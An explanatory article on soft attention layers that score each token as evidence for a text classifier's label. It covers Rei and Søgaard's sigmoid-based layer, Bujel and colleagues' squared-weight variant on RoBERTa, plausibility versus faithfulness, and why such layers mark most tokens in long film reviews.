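# Soft attention scores as evidence: which tokens weighted, mean and top-k rules mark, and whether those tokens explain the decision

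## What it means to mark tokens as evidence for a classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that reads a document and assigns it a label, such as "spam" or "favourable review". Some classifiers also highlight the words that support the label. Researchers call these words a rationale, or evidence, and study them as part of explainability, the attempt to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people.

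*Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023), a preprint on evidence in long documents, prints the scores that several classifiers gave to every word and punctuation mark in a sentence from a negative review of the film *Jack Frost*. The sentence calls the film dumb and corny, and too muddled in its own clichés to be touching. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 marks an item as evidence. One classifier marked 34 of the 39 items, including "corny" and "cliches", but also "a", "to" and the full stop. Another, whose scores were learned differently, marked 8. It also marked "corny" and "cliches", but gave "dumb" a score of 0.00 and a comma 0.99.

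Marking 34 of 39 tokens as evidence is close to useless. A shorter selection is harder to judge, because the marked tokens can represent either the words a person would have picked as reasons or the words the classifier relied on.

### Tokens and their vectors

Each score belongs to a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most other current language models, a stack of layers then revises these vectors through self-attention. For each token, a layer compares its vector with the vectors of the tokens in the text, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and builds a new vector as the weighted sum.

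After several layers, each position holds a contextual token vector. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that this vector may encode information from any or all of the other positions. The vector for "touching" in the *Jack Frost* sentence can therefore encode that the film fails to be touching. A score at that position applies to the word in its context rather than to the word alone, as Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) also stress in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*.

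BERT and similar models put a special classification token, which doesn't represent any word, in front of the text. This token's final vector serves as a summary of the whole document, and an ordinary classifier predicts the label from it. The classifiers that produced the *Jack Frost* scores instead use a soft attention layer, which gives each token a score and averages the token vectors into one document vector, using weights derived from the scores.

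Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For this reason, models such as BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, usually cut a text off at 512 tokens. Longformer, a transformer for long texts, compares each token only with its neighbours in a window and with a few global tokens, such as the classification token. The film reviews in the preprint average 686 words, so most do not fit into RoBERTa whole.

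### Learning evidence from labels alone

An obvious way to teach a classifier where the evidence lies is to train it on documents in which people have already highlighted it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected such highlights for film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Annotators marked words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film, but did not have to go out of their way to mark everything. One of the paper's authors marked 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review.

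*Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Imperial College London that preceded the preprint of the same name, calls the cost of such annotation prohibitive. The timings from 2007 suggest a more moderate cost. Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and the fourth took about four and a half times as long. But these ratios understate the added work when documents don't need to be labelled by hand, which is often the case. The labels of the film reviews came from the reviewers' own ratings, and exam essays arrive with an examiner's mark. Adding highlights to documents whose labels are free means paying a person to read every one.

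Researchers are therefore interested in classifiers that learn from document labels but still select evidence, with human highlights kept for testing. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select words from beer reviews and a second to predict the ratings from only those words, with a penalty on the number of words selected. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for a simple linear classifier. The test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts, and the reviews average only 145 words, but the result shows that labels alone can be enough to locate evidence.

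### Plausible and faithful evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Evidence is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts with human highlights, measures plausibility as agreement with those highlights. From here on, "plausibility" has this narrower meaning.

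A highlight can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose that every review of *Jack Frost* in the training data happened to be negative, and that a classifier learned to label any text containing "frost" as negative and ignore everything else. Highlighting "dumb" and "corny" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting "frost" would be faithful but implausible. The "frost" highlight would look absurd to a reader, but an engineer would need to see it to find the fault.

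Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they can spot errors from the highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So users' approval and improved performance don't test faithfulness. Human highlights don't test it either, since they record what a model should have used. Confusing convincing evidence with faithful evidence can do real harm. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with convincing but unfaithful evidence and takes the evidence for the model's reasoning.

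*Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that agreement with human highlights is a more principled standard than faithfulness for high-stakes uses, because tests of faithfulness are unsound. Those tests usually delete tokens and check whether the prediction changes, but a text with missing tokens is unlike the model's training data, and the model may reach the same label in a different way once some words are gone. These are fair objections to deletion tests, but agreement with human highlights still doesn't measure what the model used, which is what matters for the judge.

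Some evidence also suggests that one property cannot stand in for the other. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found no apparent relationship between how well models learn to identify the tokens that people highlighted and how far those tokens alone suffice for the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness directly as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

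The 2022 thesis and the 2023 preprint measure only plausibility. Bujel writes that the explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model's behaviour.

### Where a mean or a top-k rule can act

Classifiers of this kind often use a "mean" or "top-k" rule, where k is a number or percentage of tokens. These names are ambiguous because the rule can apply during training, when the classifier makes its decision, or when tokens are selected for display.

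Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a number called the loss. A mean rule adds a penalty to the loss for the gap between the average token score and the document's label, which is 1 or 0. A top-k rule in the loss pulls the highest k% of the scores towards the label and the rest towards 0. Neither rule is applied after training, but its effect on the scores remains.

To make a decision, the classifier must pool its token vectors, combining them into one document vector. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so it doesn't use token scores. Top-k pooling uses only the k tokens with the highest scores.

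A top-k display rule shows the reader the k% of tokens with the highest scores, however high or low those scores are, instead of all tokens scoring above 0.5. The rule does not by itself change the decision. Jain and colleagues use a top-k rule to select tokens by attention score, then pass the selection to a separate classifier. The hate-speech classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also presents the tokens that receive the most attention from the classification token.

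The mean and top-k variants in Bujel's thesis act in the loss. Pooling stays the same in all of them: the document vector c is a weighted average of all the token vectors t_i,

c = Σ a_i t_i, with a_i = s_i^β / Σ s_j^β,

where s_i is the token score, a_i is the attention weight and β, a fixed power, equals 2. Tokens below the 0.5 threshold therefore still contribute. A token with a score of 0.4 goes unmarked, but its weight is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16, and five such tokens together count for almost as much as one marked token with a score of 0.9, whose weight is proportional to 0.81. A reader who takes "top-k" to mean that the decision rests on k tokens will misread the thesis. The thesis even uses the term in two ways: its top-k variant has k = 50%, the share of scores that training pulls towards the label, while its top-k baseline has k = 10%, the share of tokens displayed.

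### Measuring agreement with human marks

Suppose annotators mark "dumb", "corny" and "bored" in the ten-token sentence "This dumb , corny film left me bored all evening". The base rate E, the fraction of all tokens that humans marked, is then 0.3. Suppose a classifier gives the tokens these scores: dumb 0.95, film 0.80, corny 0.70, me 0.60, bored 0.40, left 0.30, evening 0.25, This 0.20, the comma 0.10, all 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks four tokens, and the annotators also marked two of them.

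Precision (P) is the fraction of the classifier's marked tokens that humans also marked, here 2/4. Recall (R) is the fraction of human-marked tokens that the classifier also marked, here 2/3. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). F0.5 gives more weight to precision and equals 1.25PR/(0.25P + R). The table compares the classifier with two crude alternatives.

| Marked tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
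|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's four | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| All ten | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Only "dumb" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

F1 puts marking everything almost level with marking one correct word. F0.5 separates them widely.

Average precision measures how well the scores rank the human-marked tokens, regardless of the threshold. With tokens ordered from highest to lowest score, it is the mean of the precision values at each human-marked token. "Dumb" is at rank 1 (precision 1/1), "corny" at rank 3 (2/3) and "bored" at rank 5 (3/5), which gives 0.76. Mean average precision (MAP) averages this figure over all documents. If every score in the example rose above the 0.5 threshold without changing the order, average precision would stay at 0.76 but F1 would fall to 0.46. A high MAP with a low F1 therefore suggests a good ranking and a badly placed threshold.

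The F1 of marking everything follows from the base rate alone. Every human-marked token is found, so R = 1. The fraction of marked tokens that are right is simply the fraction of all tokens that humans marked, so P = E. Hence

F1 = 2E/(1 + E).

Suppose a program marks tokens at random, and let m be its marked share, the fraction of all tokens that it marks. On average its precision is still E and its recall is m, which gives an F1 of about 2Em/(E + m). This rises with m up to m = 1, so a program that has no information about where the evidence is maximises its F1 by marking the whole document. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the same for any classifier that gives every example the same score.

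On one dataset in the preprint, marking every token would have scored a higher F1 than any trained method in the comparison. The dataset consists of exam essays by learners of English, where the label is a low grade and the evidence is the grammatical errors. Bujel and colleagues include a baseline that marks about 10% of the tokens at random. Its precision, 15%, estimates the base rate of errors among tokens in the test essays, and its F1 is 0.12, as the formula for random marking predicts. At that base rate, marking every token would give an F1 of about 0.26. The best trained method scored 0.25. This was weighted soft attention, which marked 34 of the 39 tokens in the *Jack Frost* sentence. Ranked soft attention, which marked 8, had an F1 of 0.22 on the essays but scored higher than weighted soft attention on F0.5 (0.23 against 0.18) and MAP (0.19 against 0.16).

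The base rate also depends on what the annotators were asked to do. In the thesis's film-review data it is 8%, partly because each set has highlights for only one of its two labels. At that rate, marking everything would give an F1 of 0.15. DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to highlight all the evidence in some of the same reviews. Jain and colleagues report a base rate of 31% for these fuller highlights, which raises the F1 for marking everything to 0.47. An F1 of 0.40 would therefore be a strong result on the sparse highlights but worse than marking everything on the fuller ones.

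## Building a classifier with a readable score for each token

The layer that produced the *Jack Frost* scores is based on a design for short texts from Rei and Søgaard's *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018). Sequence labelling gives every token its own label, and "zero-shot" means that the training data contain no token labels. Their texts were tweets and sentences from scientific articles and learners' essays, so in this section the "document vector" usually summarises a single sentence.

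### From a token vector to a label

Rei and Søgaard used LSTMs, a kind of network that predates the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. One LSTM reads the sentence from left to right and another reads it from right to left. At each word, a small layer merges the two summaries into a token vector t_i of 200 numbers, which reflects the words on both sides.

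A feedforward layer then reduces each token vector to a single unrestricted number x_i:

x_i = v · tanh(W t_i + b) + b′.

The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets the parameters W, v, b and b′, which are the same at every position, so two tokens with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical values of x_i.

A sigmoid function turns x_i into the token score s_i, and dividing by the sum of all the scores gives the attention weight a_i:

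s_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_i)), a_i = s_i / Σ s_j.

The sigmoid maps large negative numbers to almost 0, large positive numbers to almost 1, and 0 to 0.5. The document vector c = Σ a_i t_i passes through one more small layer, which ends in another sigmoid and returns a number y between 0 and 1. If y exceeds 0.5, the classifier assigns the positive label.

Suppose a sentence has two tokens, with x values of 2.20 and −0.85. Their scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 marks only the first. Dividing the scores by their sum, 1.2, gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Each token's score therefore helps determine both whether the token is highlighted and how much its vector contributes to the prediction. Highlights that a separate program computes after training don't affect the prediction.

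### Why the layer uses a sigmoid

Most attention layers use softmax instead, which computes the weights directly from exponentials:

a_i = e^(x_i) / Σ e^(x_j).

Softmax gives tokens weights that sum to 1, so one weight can rise only if others fall. Rei and Søgaard consider this suitable for translation, where the exponential helps match each word with one word in the other language. But a sentence can contain several pieces of evidence or none. If five words are equally relevant, softmax can give each of them at most 0.2. If no word is relevant, the weights still sum to 1. The weights also have no natural threshold, since 0.2 is high in a sentence of fifty tokens but average in a sentence of five. A sigmoid scores each token separately, so any number of scores can exceed 0.5.

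Shen and Lee (2016), in *Neural Attention Models for Sequence Classification*, had already tried normalised sigmoids for classification. They called softmax "sharpening" and the sigmoid version "smoothing". In the two-token example, softmax would give weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, instead of the sigmoid version's 0.75 and 0.25. When Shen and Lee classified the purpose of utterances in telephone conversations, using the three preceding utterances as context, accuracy was 72.6% with smoothing and 69.8% with sharpening. When they predicted the key terms of posts on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, mean average precision was 50.5% with smoothing and 39.3% with sharpening. They wanted to improve classification rather than label each token. Their x values were cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid could only return numbers between 0.27 and 0.73. Rei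 and Søgaard added the idea of reading the sigmoid's output, before normalisation, as a yes-or-no answer about the token.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) confirms that softmax attention has trouble selecting no tokens. It analyses a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put almost all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. The start token carries no content, so the model can put unneeded attention there. Unnormalised attention can solve the same task exactly without attending to the start token.

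Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid isn't enough to avoid this problem. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), language models with sigmoid attention still concentrated attention on one token when the weights were normalised, but not when they were left unnormalised.

Rei and Søgaard's layer normalises the token scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The scores can therefore all be low, marking no token as evidence, but the weights can't all be zero. Multiplying every score in a sentence by the same factor leaves the weights, document vector and predicted label unchanged. They are the same, for example, whether every token scores 0.01 or 0.99. Training on the label alone would therefore not push the scores to either side of 0.5.

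### The three losses

Rei and Søgaard anchor the scores with two additional losses. Let z be a sentence's true label, 1 or 0. For each sentence, the losses are

- label loss: L1 = (y − z)²
- minimum loss: L2 = (min s_i − 0)²
- maximum loss: L3 = (max s_i − z)²

and training reduces the sum of L1 + γ(L2 + L3) over all sentences, with γ = 0.01.

The label loss relies only on the sentence labels being right. The minimum loss pulls the lowest score in every sentence towards 0, assuming that no sentence consists entirely of evidence. The maximum loss pulls the highest score in every sentence towards the sentence's label, assuming that positive sentences contain at least one piece of evidence and negative sentences contain none.

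In a negative sentence, the maximum loss constrains every token, because no score can exceed the highest one. The constraint is much weaker in a positive sentence. In a ten-token sentence with one hedging word, both additional losses are zero if that word scores 1 and the other nine tokens score 0. They are also zero if the full stop scores 0 and every other token scores 1. Only the label loss can favour the first, selective solution, and it acts on the scores through the document vector c. Raising s_i slightly moves c towards t_i, in proportion to the distance between them. If t_i is close to c, the token's score has almost no effect on the prediction, so the label loss provides almost no guidance about what the score should be.

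How well the maximum loss's assumption holds depends on the data. Rei and Søgaard's hedging sentences come from a competition on detecting uncertainty in biomedical articles, described in Farkas, Vincze and colleagues' *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (2010). Annotators marked hedge cues such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", and phrases such as "raises the question of". A sentence counts as uncertain if it contains at least one cue, so the assumption is true by definition. It is also true by definition for the learners' essays, where a sentence is incorrect if it contains at least one incorrect token. But a tweet or film review can contain both positive and negative phrases whatever its overall label. Rei and Søgaard concede in their follow-up, *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), that the assumptions are "not always true".

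Pîslar and Rei (2020), in *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees*, tested how much additional losses matter in a related network that has a separate set of scores for each possible label. Trained on sentence labels alone, the network labelled tokens better than random guessing on only one of three datasets. With the additional losses, it did so on all three. Those losses included a counterpart of the minimum and maximum losses, a language-modelling loss, and a penalty for similarity between the sets of scores, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

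### How well the scores found the evidence in sentences

The table gives token-level F1, as a percentage, for Rei and Søgaard's soft attention and three comparisons. The word-frequency method scores a word by how often the word and the short phrases around it occur in positive sentences. The gradient method uses the same trained network and estimates which words would have to change most to make the label negative. Token supervision trains on the human marks and gives an approximate upper bound.

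| Evidence | Word frequency | Gradients | Soft attention | Token supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge cues (CoNLL 2010) | 26.59 | 16.18 | 73.26 | 79.08 |
| Errors in essays (FCE) | 24.63 | 21.65 | 28.27 | 34.76 |
| Negative phrases in tweets | 16.48 | 16.90 | 19.23 | 37.02 |
| Positive phrases in tweets | 21.51 | 27.92 | 30.45 | 42.24 |

FCE stands for First Certificate in English, the exam for which the learners wrote their essays. On every task, soft attention did better than the other methods trained without token labels. It reached 93% of the supervised F1 on hedge cues and 81% on errors, but only 52% and 72% on the two tweet tasks. This pattern would fit the maximum loss helping most where its assumption is true, but four tasks can't establish that, and the tweets are difficult for other reasons. In one tweet, for example, annotators marked "have" and "SuperBowl" as positive because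 hosting the event is good for a city.

Soft attention improved on word frequency more in marking hedge cues than in ranking them. Word frequency had a MAP of 81.78%, not far behind soft attention's 87.86%. Writers hedge with a fairly small vocabulary, so counting words puts most cues near the top. But counting lacks a good threshold, and its precision was only 16%, with a recall of 80%. Soft attention had a precision of 77% at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

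On the essays, the soft attention scores contain information about where the errors are, because their precision (28%) was nearly twice the base rate of 15%. Recall was 30%, so soft attention marked about as many tokens as the annotators did. Its F1 of 28.27 was only slightly higher than the F1 of about 26 that marking every token would give.

The model that produces these scores had a slightly higher sentence-level F1 than an LSTM without attention on all four tasks, for example 84.94 against 84.42 on hedging. When Rei and Søgaard added human token labels and language-modelling losses in their follow-up, sentence-level F1 on hedging rose from 83.87 to 87.17. Human token labels can therefore improve sentence classification too, where they are already available.

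Rei and Søgaard also noticed that the detectors of positive and negative sentiment both gave "disappointing" a high score. They reason that a negative word helps the positive detector by suggesting that the positive label is wrong. A word that counts against a label can therefore score high, so a display that presents marked tokens as support for the label can be misleading.

### What went wrong on top of RoBERTa

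In *Turning transformer attention weights into zero-shot sequence labelers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) put the same layer on top of RoBERTa. RoBERTa splits some words into pieces, so they gave each word the highest score among its pieces. They kept the minimum and maximum losses, raised γ to 0.1, and replaced the squared error in the label loss with cross-entropy, another standard measure of the gap between prediction and label.

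The RoBERTa classifier was better than the LSTM at recognising uncertain sentences, with an F1 of 86.25 against 84.16. But its token-level F1 on hedge cues was 8.45, compared with 72.42 for the LSTM. RoBERTa's scores for most words in a sentence differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

Bujel and colleagues think the likely cause is that RoBERTa's lower layers have already combined information from different tokens. Rei and Søgaard's method relies on all information passing through one central attention layer, but RoBERTa applies self-attention twelve times before the scoring layer. If every token vector already encodes that the sentence contains "may", any weighted average of those vectors gives the right label. The label loss is then the same whether or not "may" gets a higher score than "the".

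Independent measurements support this account. In *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared the token vectors within each text at every layer. The vectors differed clearly at the input, but their average cosine similarity was above 0.9 in RoBERTa's last layer (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). They had trained the model to answer questions, so the figure may not apply exactly to sentence classification. *MOOSComp* (2025) reports a similar problem in a multilingual RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained to classify individual tokens. Training reduced the similarity in the later layers, but the vectors of the two classes remained very similar in the last one.

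A trained layer can tell tokens apart even when their vectors are similar, because it can amplify small differences. When Bujel and colleagues trained RoBERTa and the soft attention layer on human token labels as well as sentence labels, MAP on hedge cues was 93.32%. RoBERTa can therefore produce vectors that separate cues from other words, but training on sentence labels alone doesn't require it to. The attention layer also tended to overfit, or adapt too closely to the training data, before the rest of the classifier reached its best performance, so stopping training earlier helped.

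### Raising the scores to a power

Their remedy was the power β in the formula for the attention weights, a_i = s_i^β / Σ s_j^β. With β = 1 this is Rei and Søgaard's layer. Bujel and colleagues chose β = 2 from performance on development data, and the result is weighted soft attention. Squaring makes unequal weights more unequal but does little to scores that are already close together:

| Scores | Weights with β = 1 | Weights with β = 2 |
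|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.503 and 0.497 | 0.505 and 0.495 |

The power changes the attention weights but not the token scores. Squaring a trained classifier's scores when computing the weights therefore wouldn't move any token across the 0.5 threshold. The power can affect which tokens are marked only through training.

The mathematics of training points in two directions. A small change in s_i changes the document vector at the rate

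β (a_i / s_i)(t_i − c).

When all scores are equal, raising β from 1 to 2 doubles this rate, so the label loss has twice as much influence on each score. That should help the scores separate. But with a higher power, the classifier also needs less separation. To give one token twice the weight of another with β = 1, it needs scores such as 0.9 and 0.45, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With β = 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.64 have the same effect, and both tokens count as evidence. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how β affects the marks.

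### Results with the power, and against other methods

Bujel and colleagues compared their layer with two ways of getting word scores from an ordinary RoBERTa sentence classifier. The first, LIME, masks random words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction, which gives each word an importance score. The second scores each word by the average attention it receives in one of RoBERTa's heads, the many parallel units that make up its self-attention.

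The researchers used human marks in the development data to choose a threshold for each of the two methods and to pick the attention head with the highest MAP. The soft attention rows use the fixed threshold of 0.5. BEA 2019 is a second collection of essays with marked errors. Each cell gives F1 and then MAP, as percentages.

| Method | Errors, FCE | Errors, BEA 2019 | Hedge cues, CoNLL 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
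| Random scores | 23.19 / 33.95 | 16.73 / 27.01 | 1.63 / 14.15 |
| LIME | 24.60 / 37.90 | 2.09 / 31.41 | 57.14 / 78.44 |
| Best attention head | 24.34 / 48.04 | 19.69 / 40.55 | 25.64 / 79.82 |
| Soft attention on LSTMs | 28.73 / 48.56 | 18.53 / 31.69 | 72.42 / 87.82 |
| Soft attention on RoBERTa, β = 1 | 32.16 / 48.90 | 22.92 / 35.79 | 8.45 / 20.04 |
| Weighted soft attention on RoBERTa, β = 2 | 33.31 / 53.91 | 24.35 / 41.07 | 67.28 / 91.18 |
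| Token supervision on RoBERTa | 36.20 / 50.13 | 22.15 / 51.79 | 78.59 / 93.32 |

On hedge cues, squaring raised F1 from 8.45 to 67.28 and MAP from 20.04 to 91.18, close to the result with token supervision. The LSTM version had a higher F1 but a lower MAP. Bujel and colleagues suspect that the 0.5 threshold explains this, since weighted soft attention ranked the words better but had a precision of 59% at that threshold, against 79% for the LSTMs. Squaring helped less on the essays. In BEA 2019, the best attention head ranked errors almost as well as weighted soft attention did.

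In one sentence from the hedging data, the idea of a single type of Th17 cell "may not be correct", as there "seems to be further complexity". The cues are "may" and "seems". With β = 1, the classifier gave 0.99 to all 35 words and commas and 0.00 to the final full stop. This is the unselective solution from the ten-token example, in which the full stop satisfies the minimum loss and any other token satisfies the maximum loss. With β = 2, "may" and "seems" both scored 0.99. The only other word above 0.5 was "not", with 0.94, and most of the rest scored below 0.1. LIME gave "may" 0.54 but "seems" only 0.12, less than it gave "to". The best attention head gave "seems" 0.37 and "may" 0.17, so it missed "may" at its chosen threshold of 0.32.

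Another sentence in the same data contains no hedge cue. Weighted soft attention scored every word in it at 0.01 or less, but the attention head gave "shown" a score of 0.67. Bujel and colleagues attribute this high score to the head's weights having to sum to 1. Rei and Søgaard moved away from softmax for the same reason.

### How much of each sentence the classifier marked

The paper doesn't report marked shares, but they follow from precision and recall. At a base rate of E, the classifier's correct marks make up E × R of all tokens, and they are also a fraction P of everything it marked. The marked share is therefore

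m = E × R / P.

The precision of random marking again serves as the estimate of E, which is 0.151 for the FCE essays. With β = 1, recall was 0.854 and precision 0.198, which gives a marked share of about 65%. With β = 2, recall was again 0.854 and precision 0.208, which gives about 62%. The same calculation for the other datasets produces these approximate shares:

| Evidence | Base rate | LSTMs | RoBERTa, β = 1 | RoBERTa, β = 2 | Token supervision on RoBERTa |
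|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge cues, CoNLL 2010 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 16% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Errors, FCE | 15% | 15% | 65% | 62% | 19% |
| Errors, BEA 2019 | 10% | 57% | 66% | 61% | 3% |

The 16% for hedge cues is close to the share of test sentences that are uncertain, which Farkas and colleagues report as 790 of 5,003, or 15.8%. The sentence-level precision and recall of the RoBERTa classifier with β = 1 imply that it also labeled about 16% of the sentences uncertain. Its recall was nearly the same for hedge cues (86.1%) as for uncertain sentences (86.9%). These figures fit a classifier that marks nearly every word in the sentences it labels uncertain and almost none elsewhere. The token score repeated the sentence label, which is why it ranked words within a sentence only slightly better than random.

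Squaring fixed this on the hedging data but not on the essays. On FCE, MAP rose from 48.90 to 53.91 while the share of tokens marked hardly changed, so the errors ranked higher but most other words stayed above 0.5. In one FCE sentence about taking shuttle buses from a hotel to a conference, the classifier marked 34 of the 35 tokens with β = 1. With β = 2 it marked 20, mostly in the second half, where the errors are. The misspelling "shutel" scored 0.88, but the correct words "they are" after it scored 0.91 and 0.90, so a reader would learn roughly where to look but not which words to correct.

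A higher F1 doesn't always mean that a model ranks tokens better. On BEA 2019, weighted soft attention had a higher F1 than the classifier trained with token supervision (24.35 against 22.15), although its MAP was more than ten points lower. It marked 61% of the tokens, while the supervised classifier marked 3% and missed most of the errors.

The LSTM result on BEA 2019 suggests that RoBERTa's mixing of information isn't the only cause of over-marking. The LSTMs marked 57% of the tokens there, and their F1 of 18.53 was almost exactly what marking every token would give. The losses allow over-marking on any network because they directly train only the lowest and highest scores in a text. According to Bujel's 2023 preprint, this approach works well for single sentences but does not scale well to long documents, so the preprint introduces a loss that trains every score.

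## Why weighted soft attention marks most of a long document

On long documents, weighted soft attention gives most tokens a score close to 1, whatever the document's label. Bujel's 2023 preprint prints an example from a set of film reviews in which the positive label means a favourable review and the evidence is praise. The review in the example is unfavourable, so none of its tokens counts as evidence. Seven consecutive tokens have these scores:

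| one | of | the | most | ludicrously | conceived | efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The other six tokens in the sentence, including the full stop, also score 0.99. Ranked soft attention gives all thirteen a score of 0.00.

The maximum loss should prevent weighted soft attention from marking most of a long negative document, because it pulls the highest score in such a document towards 0. Marking nearly every token there makes this loss about as large as it can be, so an explanation has to cover why training failed to reduce it.

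### Too few trained scores

In the 2022 thesis, Bujel suspects that over-marking occurs because the minimum and maximum losses directly train only two scores per document. In a film review, two scores are a much smaller share of the total than in a sentence, so most scores get too little training. The preprint gives the same possible explanation and adds that this tends to keep scores close to their initial values.

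The preprint also reports that, on average, only 5% of tokens received a training signal. This figure must cover the whole of training, because two tokens are only 0.3% of an average film review of 686 words. The classifiers trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, so at most 40 different tokens per review, about 6% of it, could have had the lowest or highest score at some point. If the 5% applies to the film reviews, the lowest and highest scores rarely belonged to the same tokens in successive epochs. Lowering the highest score in an unfavourable review may have left another token at the top with a score of 0.99.

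The 5% figure shows that few scores received direct training, but not that the lack of direct training made scores high, although the preprint presents it as confirmation of its hypothesis.

In another experiment in the thesis, Bujel varied the strength of the signal by multiplying the minimum and maximum losses by a weight γ of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, using RoBERTa with texts cut off at 512 tokens. Token-level F1 stayed at about 6.4% on one set of film reviews and 7.1% on the other, differing by at most 0.03 percentage points across the four weights on each set. A classifier that marks practically every token would behave this way, since its F1 depends only on the base rate. Over-marking is therefore probably not limited to Longformer.

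The experiment fits the suspicion that reach matters more than strength, but the optimiser could also explain the flat results. The thesis used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Once the minimum and maximum losses dominate the gradients, increasing their weight further hardly changes the steps.

### The label loss doesn't set the level of the scores

Neither the thesis nor the preprint explains how the layer's formulas could produce over-marking. The derivations below do, starting with the label loss, which affects every token's score but doesn't push the scores toward any particular overall level.

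Multiplying every score by the same constant λ still leaves the attention weights unchanged when the scores are raised to a power β:

(λs_i)^β / Σ (λs_j)^β = s_i^β / Σ s_j^β = a_i.

Suppose a text has three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 2, their attention weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Halving the scores to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 doesn't change the weights, so the document vector and predicted label stay the same. But a threshold of 0.5 marks all three tokens before the scores are halved and none afterward.

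The label loss can therefore push one token's score above another's, but it can't control the overall level of the scores, which determines whether three tokens are marked or none. Rei and Søgaard added minimum and maximum losses to anchor the scores, but in a 686-word review these rely on two tokens to set the level for all the others.

A classifier can mark too many tokens without becoming less accurate. If every token scores 0.99, the document vector is the average of the token vectors, which can be enough to predict the label. In the thesis, weighted soft attention had a document-level F1 of 94.89% on one set of film reviews and 93.67% on the other, compared with 94.14% and 94.12% for an ordinary Longformer classifier. Someone who monitored only label accuracy would not notice that the highlights had become useless.

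### One score has little effect on a long document

The label loss can still change the scores relative to one another, but its influence on any single score is weak in a long document. The document vector is c = Σ s_j^β t_j / Σ s_j^β, and its derivative with respect to s_i is β (a_i / s_i)(t_i − c). If all N tokens have the same score s, each attention weight a_i is 1/N, and the factor multiplying (t_i − c) is β/(Ns). With β = 2 and scores of 0.99, this factor is about 0.10 for a sentence of 20 tokens and 0.003 for a review of 686. The prediction depends on the scores only through c, so the label loss has about 1/34 as much influence on each score in the review as in the sentence.

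The remaining factor, t_i − c, shrinks as the token vectors become more alike. For vectors of equal length with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, t_i − c is still about a third as long as the vectors. Shi and colleagues found similarities above 0.9 in RoBERTa's last layer, so similarity may weaken the signal by a factor of three or more. At that level of similarity, document length has a larger effect than similarity does.

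But these figures describe a change to one score while the others stay fixed, and training doesn't work like that. All tokens share the scorer's parameters, so a step in training changes all the x_i at once. For small changes dx_i, the document vector changes by

dc = β Σ a_i (1 − s_i)(t_i − c) dx_i.

The attention weights sum to 1, so this is an average over the tokens and doesn't have to shrink as the document grows. If praise has a recognisable direction in the token vectors, the shared parameters can learn to raise the scores of hundreds of words of praise together. So the small effect of each token explains why training can't adjust tokens one by one, but it doesn't explain why the scorer fails to learn a general rule.

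### High scores are hard to lower

The last formula contains the factor 1 − s_i, which is 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The label loss therefore has about one-fiftieth as much influence on the shared scorer when all the scores are 0.99 as when they are all 0.5, regardless of the document's length.

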